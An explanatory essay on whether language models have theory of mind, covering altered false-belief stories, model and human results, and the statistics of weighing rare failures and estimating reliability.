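| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
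| The character draws a conclusion from someone's tastes | 38% | 26% |
| Someone who usually lies tells the character what is inside | 36% | 61% |
| The character cannot read the label | 35% | 27% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 33% | 24% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On unaltered stories, direct answers ranged from 27% correct for Vicuna, an older model, to 100% for Llama 3. Vicuna's results are of little use for judging whether an alteration destroyed an ability, because it had not shown the ability on the unaltered stories. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3, whose score fell from 100% to 43% with transparent containers, 25% when the character could not read and 20% with "on". It stayed at 100% when the only change was an irrelevant detail and was 93% when the question was about another character, so making a story longer or less familiar was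 not enough to lower its score much.

These percentages come from very few questions. Each model answered at most 14 questions for each kind of alteration, and only eight about characters who cannot read. Llama 3's 43% is six right answers out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 67%. Nickel and colleagues call a model's robustness "limited" if it scores above 50% on at least five kinds of alteration, and say that only Llama 3 and DBRX qualify. But in their table of direct answers, Llama 2 also scores above 50% on five, while Llama 3 does so on only four and scores exactly 50% on two more. With so few questions, a 50% cut-off can't reliably separate the models.

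The size of the overall drop also depends on which questions are counted. Across all 16 questions for each story, including those about the facts and about characters who know the truth, the six models averaged 85% on the unaltered stories and 79% on the whole set. This drop is much smaller than the one in the table because the alterations mainly affect questions where belief and reality would normally differ, and averaging over all the questions dilutes the effect.

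Not all of the new alterations are trivial. In the one about tastes, Esther shakes a gift box, and the contents sound like chocolate truffles or licorice. A card says that the present is from her parents, who are sure she will like it. She has told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she should expect truffles. The box contains licorice. Esther still has a false belief, but the reader has to work it out from several clues. Failing this story is therefore less surprising than failing to realise that Sam can see through a transparent bag, and should count as weaker evidence that the model was using a shortcut.

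### When reasoning step by step helped

Step-by-step prompting raised the average score by 22 percentage points on unaltered stories, 25 on stories about liars and 12 on stories with irrelevant details. The gain on stories about liars is fairly convincing despite the small sample, because all six models improved.

The average fell by 8 to 12 points on four kinds of alteration. The two largest drops, on automatic changes and tastes, amount to between one and two questions per model, so chance could account for much of them. The drop on automatic changes is more consistent, since four models did worse and none did better. Llama 3 improved on transparent containers, "on" and unreadable labels when it reasoned step by step, but it still got only 57%, 40% and 38% right.

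Nickel and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting can lead a model to give too little weight to early details in a story. If a story begins with the fact that Charlie cannot read, the model has to use that fact several sentences later, when Charlie looks at the label. A model that updates its account of Charlie's belief after each sentence may instead answer as if Charlie had read the label.

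To test whether the models' written steps were related to their answers, they worked out by hand which beliefs the character could have after each sentence, then checked the steps against these sequences. Correct steps and correct answers tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58 (1 would mean that they always did). For five of the six models, step-by-step prompting helped substantially only when the steps were correct. The sixth, Mixtral, improved even when its steps were wrong. The other models' wrong answers often followed from a mistake about the character's belief in an earlier step.

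### Which alterations remain hard

In study after study, models did badly on the transfer task when the containers were transparent or when "in" was changed to "on". Davinci-003 gave the correct location a probability of about 0% on both "thinks" prompts, and GPT-4 scored 0% on both sets of stories in 2023. The six open models also did badly on these alterations, although their scores combine transfer and contents stories. More recently, de Haan and colleagues gave newly written versions to GPT-5 and other models, most of which reasoned before answering. None solved the "on" stories, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit on the transparent-container stories.

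Models have made more progress with stories that state the relevant fact outright. GPT-4 usually answered correctly when someone told the character about the move. The version that Kosinski tested later in 2023 must have handled such stories in at least the 12 transfer tasks it solved, since each task included one as a control. All the models that de Haan and colleagues tested got the phone-call story right at least once, and those that reasoned first got it right every time. Llama 3, which is much weaker than current models, also scored 93% on questions about the other character.

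The label alterations are of intermediate difficulty. Davinci-003 failed them and the open models from 2023 and 2024 still found them hard, but the newer models in the study by de Haan and colleagues solved most of them, including the transparent bag. So in at least one kind of story, those models can use the fact that a container is transparent. Ullman's popcorn story states that "you can see what is inside", whereas in the cat story the reader has to infer that John will see the cat as soon as he walks in. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models do significantly better when the story makes such inferences explicit.

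## Whether these failures show a missing ability

A test-taker can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child who can add may get a sum wrong because the print is too small to read. Reading small print is an auxiliary demand, something the task requires besides the ability being tested. A wrong answer is good evidence of missing competence only if the test-taker could meet the auxiliary demands.

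In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski objects that davinci-003 may have failed Ullman's stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. He compares the stories to an intelligence-test question that underprivileged children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta (a series of boat races) was.

Ullman has since accepted much of the general point. In a joint paper, he, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa say that a model might fail an altered story because it can't update a character's belief, because it can't combine what it knows about people with what it knows about plastic, or because the longer story overloads it. They expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because only more complicated stories, with more characters, more text and more physics, will make the models fail. They recommend that experimenters list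 the auxiliary demands of each task, check separately whether the model can meet them, and give the same items to people instead of assuming people get them all right. They make an exception for products that could harm their users, because developers may want the model in such a product to cope with any situation, however complicated, whatever the reason for a failure.

### The missing step in the transparent-bag story

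Kosinski's suggestion about transparency can be tested. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, by Zhiqiang Pi and three colleagues, takes a story that models fail and explicitly states one of the inferences the reader would normally have to make. If a model was failing because it didn't make that inference, its score should rise.

The experimenters used 14 contents stories with transparent containers from the set by Shapira and colleagues. In one, a transparent container in the freezer is full of ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each version of each story 20 times at a temperature of 1, so each percentage in the table comes from 280 answers. Guessing would give 50%.

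| What the story tells the reader | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
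| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. When the story said that anyone could see inside the container, GPT-4 still chose the label four times out of five. This counts against a vocabulary gap as the cause of the error, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood transparency. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped both models, but they still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 came close to its usual score on unaltered stories only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

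The experimenters added the versions about visualising and about recognising the label to test two other explanations. The extra sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence, and it mentions Anna's mental state, which might prompt the model to consider her mind. Both effects seem to have helped a little, but neither explains the rise to 90%. The improvement is also hard to attribute to memorised text, since the expanded stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones GPT-4 failed.

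So GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. Pi and his colleagues consider this inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, which would make it more than an auxiliary demand. Unlike knowing what a regatta is, knowing that people learn from what they see is knowledge about people. But the phrase "recognises what is inside" nearly gives the answer away, so the 90% result is weak evidence that GPT-4 could attribute beliefs once the obstacle was removed.

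GPT-4 could make a very similar inference in other stories. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam opens the bag, looks inside and then reads the misleading label. The same June 2023 release of GPT-4 completed the sentence about her belief with "popcorn" 88.5% of the time, and it passed this kind of control in at least the 18 contents tasks it solved. So it could infer a character's belief when she opened a container and looked inside, but usually not when she looked at a transparent one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different stories and prompts. It suggests that GPT-4 had some grasp of how seeing leads to belief, but that, unlike most adults' understanding, this grasp depended heavily on how the story described seeing.

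### How people do on the altered stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Of their 1,907 participants, 250 each took one of five established tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, tactless remarks and the reasons people say things that aren't literally true. Another 757 read false-belief stories in standard or altered form, and 900 took a follow-up to the test on tactless remarks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, took each of the five tests in 15 separate sessions.

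All three models and nearly all the people answered the standard false-belief stories correctly, including new ones written for the study. Five people made one mistake each, typically by giving an answer too vague to count as correct, such as "He'll look in the room".

The altered stories were a late addition. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), a reviewer complained that the new stories all had the old plot and supplied a story that GPT-4 got wrong. In it, Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking out their concert tickets but moves them to another pocket only after Anna is back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the original pocket. The reviewer guessed that psychologists who had seen too many Sally-Anne stories might also get this one wrong if they skimmed it.

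Strachan and colleagues responded by testing Ullman's four changes to the transfer story, applying each change to three stories. About 50 people read each version, and each person read only one. The models answered each version 15 times in separate chats. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that people failed when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Like the models, they tended to say that the character would look where he or she had left the object. But people passed when someone told the character about the move in advance, and when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the stories with the advance warning as well as the two that people failed. LLaMA2-70B also did badly overall but consistently passed the question about the mover.

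People failed the stories in which the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room, and passed those in which the character already knows it. The wording of the question may explain this. It asks "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?", but someone who sees a cat at once has no need to look for it. A reader may therefore imagine John walking in, expecting the cat to be in the glass chest and glancing there first, which would be a sensible answer to a badly framed question. Some participants may instead have recognised the usual plot and stopped reading closely. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither means that adults lack theory of mind. The same wrong answer from a model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

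The supplement describes both people and models as failing, but Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse. It plots the scores without stating the percentages. The results also cover only transfer stories. Pi and his colleagues cite them as evidence that people struggle with a transparent container in the contents task, but nobody in this experiment read a story about a misleading label. How people would do on Ullman's versions of the popcorn story is still unknown.

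### A low score from caution and a high score from bias

On another test, which uses stories about faux pas, further questions reversed the interpretation of two models' scores. A faux pas is a remark that offends someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Strachan and colleagues scored one question, whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

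GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. LLaMA2-70B, which had done worse than people on irony, hints and non-literal remarks, did better than people here and got a perfect score in all but one session.

The GPT models claimed that the speaker knew in only two of 349 answers. In most of the rest, they replied that the story didn't contain enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might be unable to work out what the speaker knew, they might identify both possibilities without ranking them, or they might treat ignorance as likelier but avoid committing to an answer. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly and GPT-3.5 most of them, which fits the third explanation.

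Strachan and colleagues suspect that this caution came from training meant to stop the models from making things up, though they did not test that. The reviewer who had asked for altered stories objected that a model this cautious should also have refused to interpret hints, yet GPT-4 interpreted them better than people did. The team replied that a question about a hint lets the model speculate freely, whereas the faux pas question requires a verdict. The expected verdict is itself debatable. Another reviewer agreed with GPT-4 that one story, about a guest who says he dislikes apple pie, left unclear what the speaker knew, and only 78% of people gave the expected answer to it, compared with 92% for the story about the curtains.

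The right answer to the reworded question was always that the speaker probably didn't know, so a model that always attributed ignorance would have got full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the first ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming, which suggests that she doesn't recognise him. In the second, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does. In the third, she asks him where the bar is, which gives no indication either way.

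People and both GPT models shifted their answers in the right direction for each ending. GPT-4 still declined to choose more often than people did, in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral endings compared with 28 of 303. LLaMA2-70B was more likely to answer that the speaker didn't know after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral remark and the one implying knowledge. It also answered every time that someone had said something they shouldn't have, even when Amanda only asked about the bar. Its near-perfect score on the original test was probably due in large part to a bias towards attributing ignorance.

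GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded test is good evidence that its low score on the original question was misleading, but weaker evidence about how it reached the right answers. When GPT-4 explained its answers, its most common explanation was circular, for example that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had spoken without realising it. A model that reasoned well about Lisa should be able to say more than that.

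In the failures Ullman found, davinci-003 gave the wrong answer a probability of 87% or more on all eight prompts containing "believes" or "thinks". Caution does not explain these failures, because a cautious answer would have been that the story left Sam's belief unclear.

### What the wording suggests

Children watching Sally and Anne see everything in the room and choose what to pay attention to. A written story contains only what the writer chose to mention, and readers usually assume those details are there for a reason. Hu and colleagues show how this assumption could mislead, using a version of the transparent-bag story that adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Anyone watching Sam would take that for granted, but stating it in writing may suggest that she has only the label to judge by.

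Their second example comes from the stories by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", it is labeled as holding video files. A computer engineer reads the label after her boss has told her to ignore it. The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused, but the right answer is that she isn't. Shapira and colleagues suggested that training chatbots to be helpful makes them pay too much attention to such details. People may be better at discounting them, particularly if they know they are taking a test, but neither group tested this.

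Direct evidence supports Kosinski's worry that a word such as "thinks" hints at a false belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses of 613 people and 41 open models to the same transfer stories. In half the stories the character sees the object being moved, and in the other half the character is away. Each story ends with either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The order of the two places also varies, and each is mentioned twice, so a model can't succeed by choosing the place mentioned most often. Each person completed one story. For the models, the experimenters compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places.

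Both people and models were more likely to name the object's original location after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect in people was about as large as the average effect across models. This is possibly because English speakers tend to say "John thinks it's in the box" when they doubt that it is, and "John knows" otherwise. Both models and people could learn that association from text.

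The models differed from people much more in how they responded to what the character had seen. What the character had seen reliably affected the answers of only 14 of the 41 models, and it affected people's answers more than any model's. People got 82.7% right, the best model 74.5% and the average model 56.4%; guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better, gaining about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so these scores don't show what language models in general can do. The bias from "thinks" isn't evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind, since people have it too. Adults also get about one in six answers wrong when reading short stories of this kind.

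Models may also lack some human biases. People who know the truth tend to overestimate how much others know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's paper on this bias in language models is subtitled "Perfect Theory of Mind or Missing Human Biases?" It appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

A high score may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. Strachan and colleagues point out that people who answer the Sally-Anne question have to set aside their own view of where the marble is. A language model may have no such view, which would make the task easier for it. But when Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2022, it often named the object's actual location, so being a language model was not enough to give it this advantage.

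### Which of Ullman's cases survive

These findings weaken some of Ullman's eight cases much more than others.

| Altered story | Another explanation for the wrong answer | Value as evidence of a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Models miss the step from looking at the bag to recognising what is in it | Moderate, since that step is partly about minds |
| Sam cannot read | The prompt demands a belief that the story doesn't give her | Low |
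| A trusted friend has warned Sam | The story draws attention to the label | High, but without results from people |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag | Her behaviour is odd, and "believes" hints at a mistake | Moderate |
| The cat's containers are transparent | People fail this too | Low |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | People fail this too | Low |
| Mark phones John about the move | The last sentence hints that John doesn't know | High, since people pass despite the hint |
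| The question is about Mark | The model may lose track of which man the question is about | Moderate to high |

The phone call story is the best case for a missing ability. It requires no knowledge of plastic or lines of sight, and it states that John believes Mark. Its weakness was the closing sentence about what John doesn't know, which seems to contradict the call. But Strachan and colleagues kept that sentence in the version they gave to people, who still passed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same version. The word "thinks" can't explain the failures either, because the question was where John would look. Davinci-003 also assigned almost all the probability to the wrong place on Ullman's version of that prompt.

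The friend's warning to Sam is similar. Davinci-003 strongly preferred "chocolate" even on the prompt that didn't mention belief. The label may have skewed the model's answer, but a reader who keeps track of what Sam has been told should be able to ignore it. A test with people would show whether the wording is fair.

The question about Mark requires no knowledge of physics, because he moved the cat and so knows where it is. People also answered it correctly, so the model's error is hard to attribute to a flaw in the story. But people were asked where Mark would look, and davinci-003 was nearly undecided on that wording. It was almost certain of the wrong place only when the prompt used "thinks". That word also makes people more likely to make the same mistake, though Trott and colleagues found no evidence that the effect on people is as large. The model might also have answered as if the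 question were about John. That would be an error in following the story rather than a false idea of what Mark knows, although the test is largely about keeping track of who knows what. In the story in which Sam labels the bag herself, the error was likewise much weaker on the less direct prompt.

So at least the failures on the phone call, the friend's warning and the question about Mark remain evidence that davinci-003 lacked the ability, and the phone call is also evidence that the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked it. The more recent reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested could handle the phone call. Most of them still failed two changes to the cat story, the same two that people failed.

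## Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Davinci-003 did well on the standard stories but failed the ones about the phone call, the friend's warning and Mark. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh the average score, even if someone might dismiss them as outliers. In his view, a machine that succeeds 20 times and fails once doesn't deserve a pass.

### The multiplication example

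His example is a machine that someone claims has learned to multiply, though others suspect it has only memorised questions and their answers. It gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is 100 out of 101, or just over 99%, but it would be odd to conclude it has mastered 99% of multiplication. The failure suggests it never learned the general method.

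There are only 81 ways to multiply one digit from 1 to 9 by another, so a machine could easily store all the answers, but there are 810,000 ways to multiply two three-digit numbers. A machine that calculates and a machine that looks up answers will both get the small products right, so testing another hundred small products would not help tell them apart.

The argument has two premises. First, a general procedure still works after simple changes to the input, just as long multiplication works for both 13 × 21 and 213 × 261. Second, a shortcut also gives right answers on familiar items, so success on those items is no evidence against a shortcut.

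The first premise needs some care, because people who know long multiplication sometimes get 213 × 261 wrong. The calculation takes nine one-digit products and some carrying. Someone who writes 55,493 instead of 55,593 has probably made a slip in adding up, while someone who writes 21 has probably not multiplied at all. But a false-belief question usually has only two plausible answers, so a single wrong answer doesn't show how close the model came.

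The second premise applies better to the 2023 version of Kosinski's test than to the final one, which includes true-belief controls that catch the simplest shortcuts. GPT-4's successes on the final version are therefore stronger evidence of theory of mind than a list of correct one-digit products is of the ability to multiply.

### How far one failure shifts the odds

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Suppose a model either has learned a general procedure for working out beliefs or uses a shortcut. After a test result, the new odds of the first hypothesis against the second are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

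The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that both kinds of model always pass standard stories, and that on an altered story a model using the general procedure fails 5% of the time and a model using the shortcut fails 90% of the time. The last two rows are for an altered story that competent people fail half the time.

| Result | Probability with a general procedure | Probability with a shortcut | Effect on the odds |
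|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a standard story | 100% | 100% | none |
| Fails an altered story | 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 towards the shortcut |
| Passes an altered story | 95% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 towards the general procedure |
| Fails a confusing altered story | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 towards the shortcut |
| Passes a confusing altered story | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 towards the general procedure |

Passing a hundred standard tests leaves the odds that the model uses a shortcut unchanged, because each pass multiplies them by 1. Failing one altered test multiplies them by 18. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 95% confident that the model uses a shortcut, and someone who began at 18 to 1 in favour of the general procedure would be undecided.

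Enough passes on standard stories can offset the failure if each pass provides even a little evidence. For example, if the general procedure passes 99% of standard stories and the shortcut passes 97%, it would take 142 standard passes to offset one failure on an altered story.

The weight of a result in this calculation depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict it, whether it is a pass or a failure. Passing an altered story is therefore strong evidence too, and two altered passes and one altered failure favour the general procedure by about 5 to 1. Ullman's conclusion holds when the successes come from familiar items and the failure comes from one on which the two hypotheses predict different results. It does not extend to a model that passes most altered stories and fails a few.

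The figure of 18 also depends heavily on how often competent people fail the same item. If they fail half the time, it falls to 1.8, which is why failures on the transparent containers and the cat on the box are weak evidence. People pass the phone call item, so its figure could be close to 18.

The ratios for all eight of Ullman's stories can be multiplied only if the eight results are independent under each hypothesis. Multiplying them would give odds of about 11 billion to 1, but the results come from one model and two base stories, and all four cat stories keep nearly the same misleading last sentence. If that sentence causes one failure, it will probably cause others.

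An altered story can also lose its value as a test. Hu and colleagues imagine a multiplication machine that adds the correct answer to its stored table each time it fails. Its score keeps rising, though it still only looks up answers. Once 213 × 261 is in the table, a right answer to that question is no longer evidence that the machine calculates. Ullman's stories would lose their value in the same way if developers trained a model on them.

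The two hypotheses leave out a model that has learned part of the method. Such a model might know that people believe what a trusted friend tells them, but not that they notice an object in plain view. It would fail the story about the cat on the box as often as a model using a shortcut would, so that failure could not separate the two, though the phone-call story could. Ullman's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that davinci-003 had a general procedure. He went further and wrote that the simplest explanation was that such models "haven't learned yet anything like Theory-of-Mind". But a single failure at 213 × 261 does not show whether someone has only memorised the one-digit products or can also multiply two-digit numbers.

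### Kosinski's reply

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski objects that people should interpret a model's mistakes as rigorously as its successes. Ullman built eight stories from two of the 40 tasks, and Kosinski calls such examples anecdotal. He compares tasks a model can't solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones. Seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show the ratio of white to black.

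Ullman accepted that davinci-003 passed the standard stories but denied that it did so by a general method. The swan comparison would refute a claim that the model could solve no belief tasks, which Ullman did not make. Philosophers usually use swans to make the opposite point, that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. A failure is similar evidence against a general method, but less decisive, because someone with a general method can still make mistakes.

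Kosinski's own scoring rule relies on Ullman's principle. A model fails the whole task if it gets even one of the 16 prompts wrong, because the wrong answer may reveal a shortcut that happened to work on the other 15. He applies the principle within each task and then averages across tasks, whereas Ullman would apply it across tasks as well.

Kosinski is right about the ratio. The likelihood calculation depends on how often a shortcut and a general procedure would each fail a given class of stories. To estimate how often the model itself fails them, a tester needs many stories from that class, and eight that a critic wrote and selected aren't enough.

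He adds that even a well-designed study can't prove that models lack theory of mind, because a statistical test can only reject the null hypothesis or fail to reject it. That is true of significance tests, but a likelihood ratio can favour the absence of an ability as easily as its presence. Researchers can also put an upper limit on how often a model succeeds. GPT-4 got no belief questions right on the roughly 13 stories with transparent containers that Shapira and colleagues gave it. A model that solves 21% of such stories would have less than a 5% chance of failing 13 in a row. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 rarely solves these stories, though it doesn't show that it never does.

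### When the tester chooses the failures

Suppose a model has a general procedure and gets 5% of altered stories wrong at random. A tester who tries one alteration has a 5% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who tries 20 will see at least one with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the tester publishes only that failure, readers who use the ratio of 18 will greatly overestimate the evidence it provides. A shortcut that fails 90% of the time is almost certain to fail at least once in 20 attempts, so the correct ratio is about 1/0.64, or 1.6. A published failure is much weaker evidence when the number of attempts is unknown.

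This criticism applies to Ullman, who doesn't report how many alterations he tried. But he reported eight stories, and the model gave at least one wrong answer on each. If the model had made random errors on 5% of stories, he would have needed about 160 attempts on average to collect eight. Even at an error rate of 20%, he would have needed about 40. Selection on that scale seems unlikely, especially as he worked with the two stories that Kosinski had presented in detail instead of searching all 40 for weak ones. Some selection could still have made the model look worse than it was, since 15 wrong answers out of 16 may not be typical of all simple alterations.

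*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes an extreme form of the problem. Researchers sometimes build test sets by asking people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any errors at all, they can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will probably do badly on it too. Bowman points out that they could do the same to a careful human, since people who label language data often disagree about matters of judgement. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

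This doesn't apply in the same way to the whole set by Shapira and colleagues. They applied each of Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories whether or not a model failed the altered story, so the scores can estimate how often GPT-4 fails a given type of alteration. But the types came from Ullman, who reported them because davinci-003 had failed them, so an average over all the types would be weak evidence of how well a model handles simple changes in general.

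Bowman also warns against citing an old model's failures as if they were current. In 2017 Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on one altered set. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the same altered set, but researchers kept citing the 2017 results as evidence about deep learning in general. Similarly, davinci-003's failures are evidence only about that model.

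### Random slips and failures that repeat

A model that makes occasional mistakes and one that always fails the same kind of story can have the same average score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They propose running every task several times and measuring the agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of runs in which it succeeds. The measure is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

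Two other common measures are the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts and the chance of success in all *k*. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) recommends the second as the stricter test of consistency. The table shows all of these measures for two invented models with the same average.

| | Passes every story 70% of the time | Always passes 70% of stories and always fails the rest |
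|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.8% | 70% |
| Success in all five attempts | 17% | 70% |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 1 |

The first model can solve every story but is unreliable. The second is perfectly consistent but has a definite gap in what it can solve, so it fits Ullman's argument better. High consistency alone doesn't show ability, because a model that always repeats the label would also score 1.

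Running one story repeatedly only averages out the randomness in the model's choice of words. Kosinski's 1,000 completions per example gave him a margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points, but only for that prompt about that story. If the story contains a misleading phrase or a stray double space, all 1,000 runs will include it. To find out whether a model has trouble with transparent containers, a tester needs new stories about them, with different characters, objects and wording.

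An average can make complete failure on a few kinds of story look like a moderate, patchy grasp of belief. De Haan and colleagues recently gave models new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight changes, with two scores for each change. Claude, with reasoning switched on, averaged 71% across the 14 scores. It got full marks on five kinds of change and zero on the other two, which involved transparent containers and an object that is on a container instead of in it. GPT-5 averaged 68%, but it also lost marks on stories about labels.

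The zeros are unlikely to be random slips, because the other models did badly on the same two kinds of change. But de Haan and colleagues wrote only one new story for each kind, so something odd about a story could have misled several models. They suggest that these two changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the room, although people also did badly on Ullman's versions. The repeated failure is therefore a reason to study these stories more closely, but it is only weak evidence that the models use a shortcut for belief in general.

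### Rare failures as a measure of reliability

So far the question has been what a model has learned. A company that wants to use the model asks instead how often it will go wrong. The same failure can matter a great deal for one question and hardly at all for the other.

Suppose a model fails 90% of stories about mislabelled transparent bags, and such bags come up in one conversation out of 10,000. It will make about nine of these errors in 100,000 conversations, though they may be strong evidence that it relies on a shortcut. A model that understands belief but slips at random in 2% of conversations will make about 2,000 errors in the same number. Those slips are only weak evidence against its understanding, but a customer would have much more reason to worry about them.

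For reliability, a run of successes does count, and statisticians have a simple way to measure how much. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level:

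upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when a new operation had not yet led to a disaster in a series of more than 30 patients.

A model that solved all 40 of Kosinski's tasks could still fail up to 7.2% of tasks of that kind, or about one in 14. The limit would be below 0.5% if the 640 prompts were independent trials, but the 16 prompts in each task share a plot, so a model that misunderstands one may misunderstand several.

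Safety testers have the same difficulty, even with larger test sets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to tests that try to provoke a model into harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%. A tester needs 299 clean results to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and almost 3,000 to rule out one in a thousand. If a model's true rate is one in a thousand, a set of 313 prompts will produce no failures 73% of the time.

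These limits hold only for questions like the ones in the test. A thousand clean results on standard Sally-Anne stories would put the failure rate on such stories below 0.3%, but would give no limit for stories with phone calls. So a systematic gap can also undermine an estimate of reliability if it lies in a kind of situation that users meet but testers left out.

Some researchers try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates how likely a model is to fail on each question in a sample. If a fraction *F* of questions have a failure probability below some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one question above it among *n* new ones is 1 − *F*ⁿ. With *F* at 99.99%, there is a 63% chance that 10,000 new questions will include at least one above the threshold. The researchers tested the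 method on 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. Using 30% of the queries, they made reliable predictions about the other 70%. But the queries were paraphrases of the same originals, so this was easier than predicting how a model will handle new kinds of question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts for much larger numbers of queries and assumes that future queries will resemble past ones.

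Mistakes in the answer key become a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions and a model really fails 0.5% of them. If the model gives the right answer where the key is wrong, about four out of five of its apparent failures will be errors in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected or removed faulty questions from 15 popular tests for this reason. The leading models of the time still failed some simple questions on the cleaned versions, including primary-school arithmetic problems, and some failures followed recognisable patterns. Ullman's story about the label that Sam can't read shows that belief stories need the same checking.

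### How to report the results

A table with one row for the standard stories and one for each kind of alteration would settle much of the dispute about averages, because it would show whether the errors are scattered or systematic.

The lowest score in the table deserves attention, but it is also the score that chance is most likely to have distorted. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten categories, and the test has ten stories per category. The model has a 52% chance of scoring 70% or less in at least one category, although none is weak. Choosing the worst of ten results is the same kind of selection as trying 20 alterations and publishing one failure. Testers can guard against this by writing new stories for the worst category and reporting the score on those. To show that a model fails fewer than 5% of the stories in a category, the model would have to answer 59 stories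 without an error, many more than most studies of altered belief stories have used.

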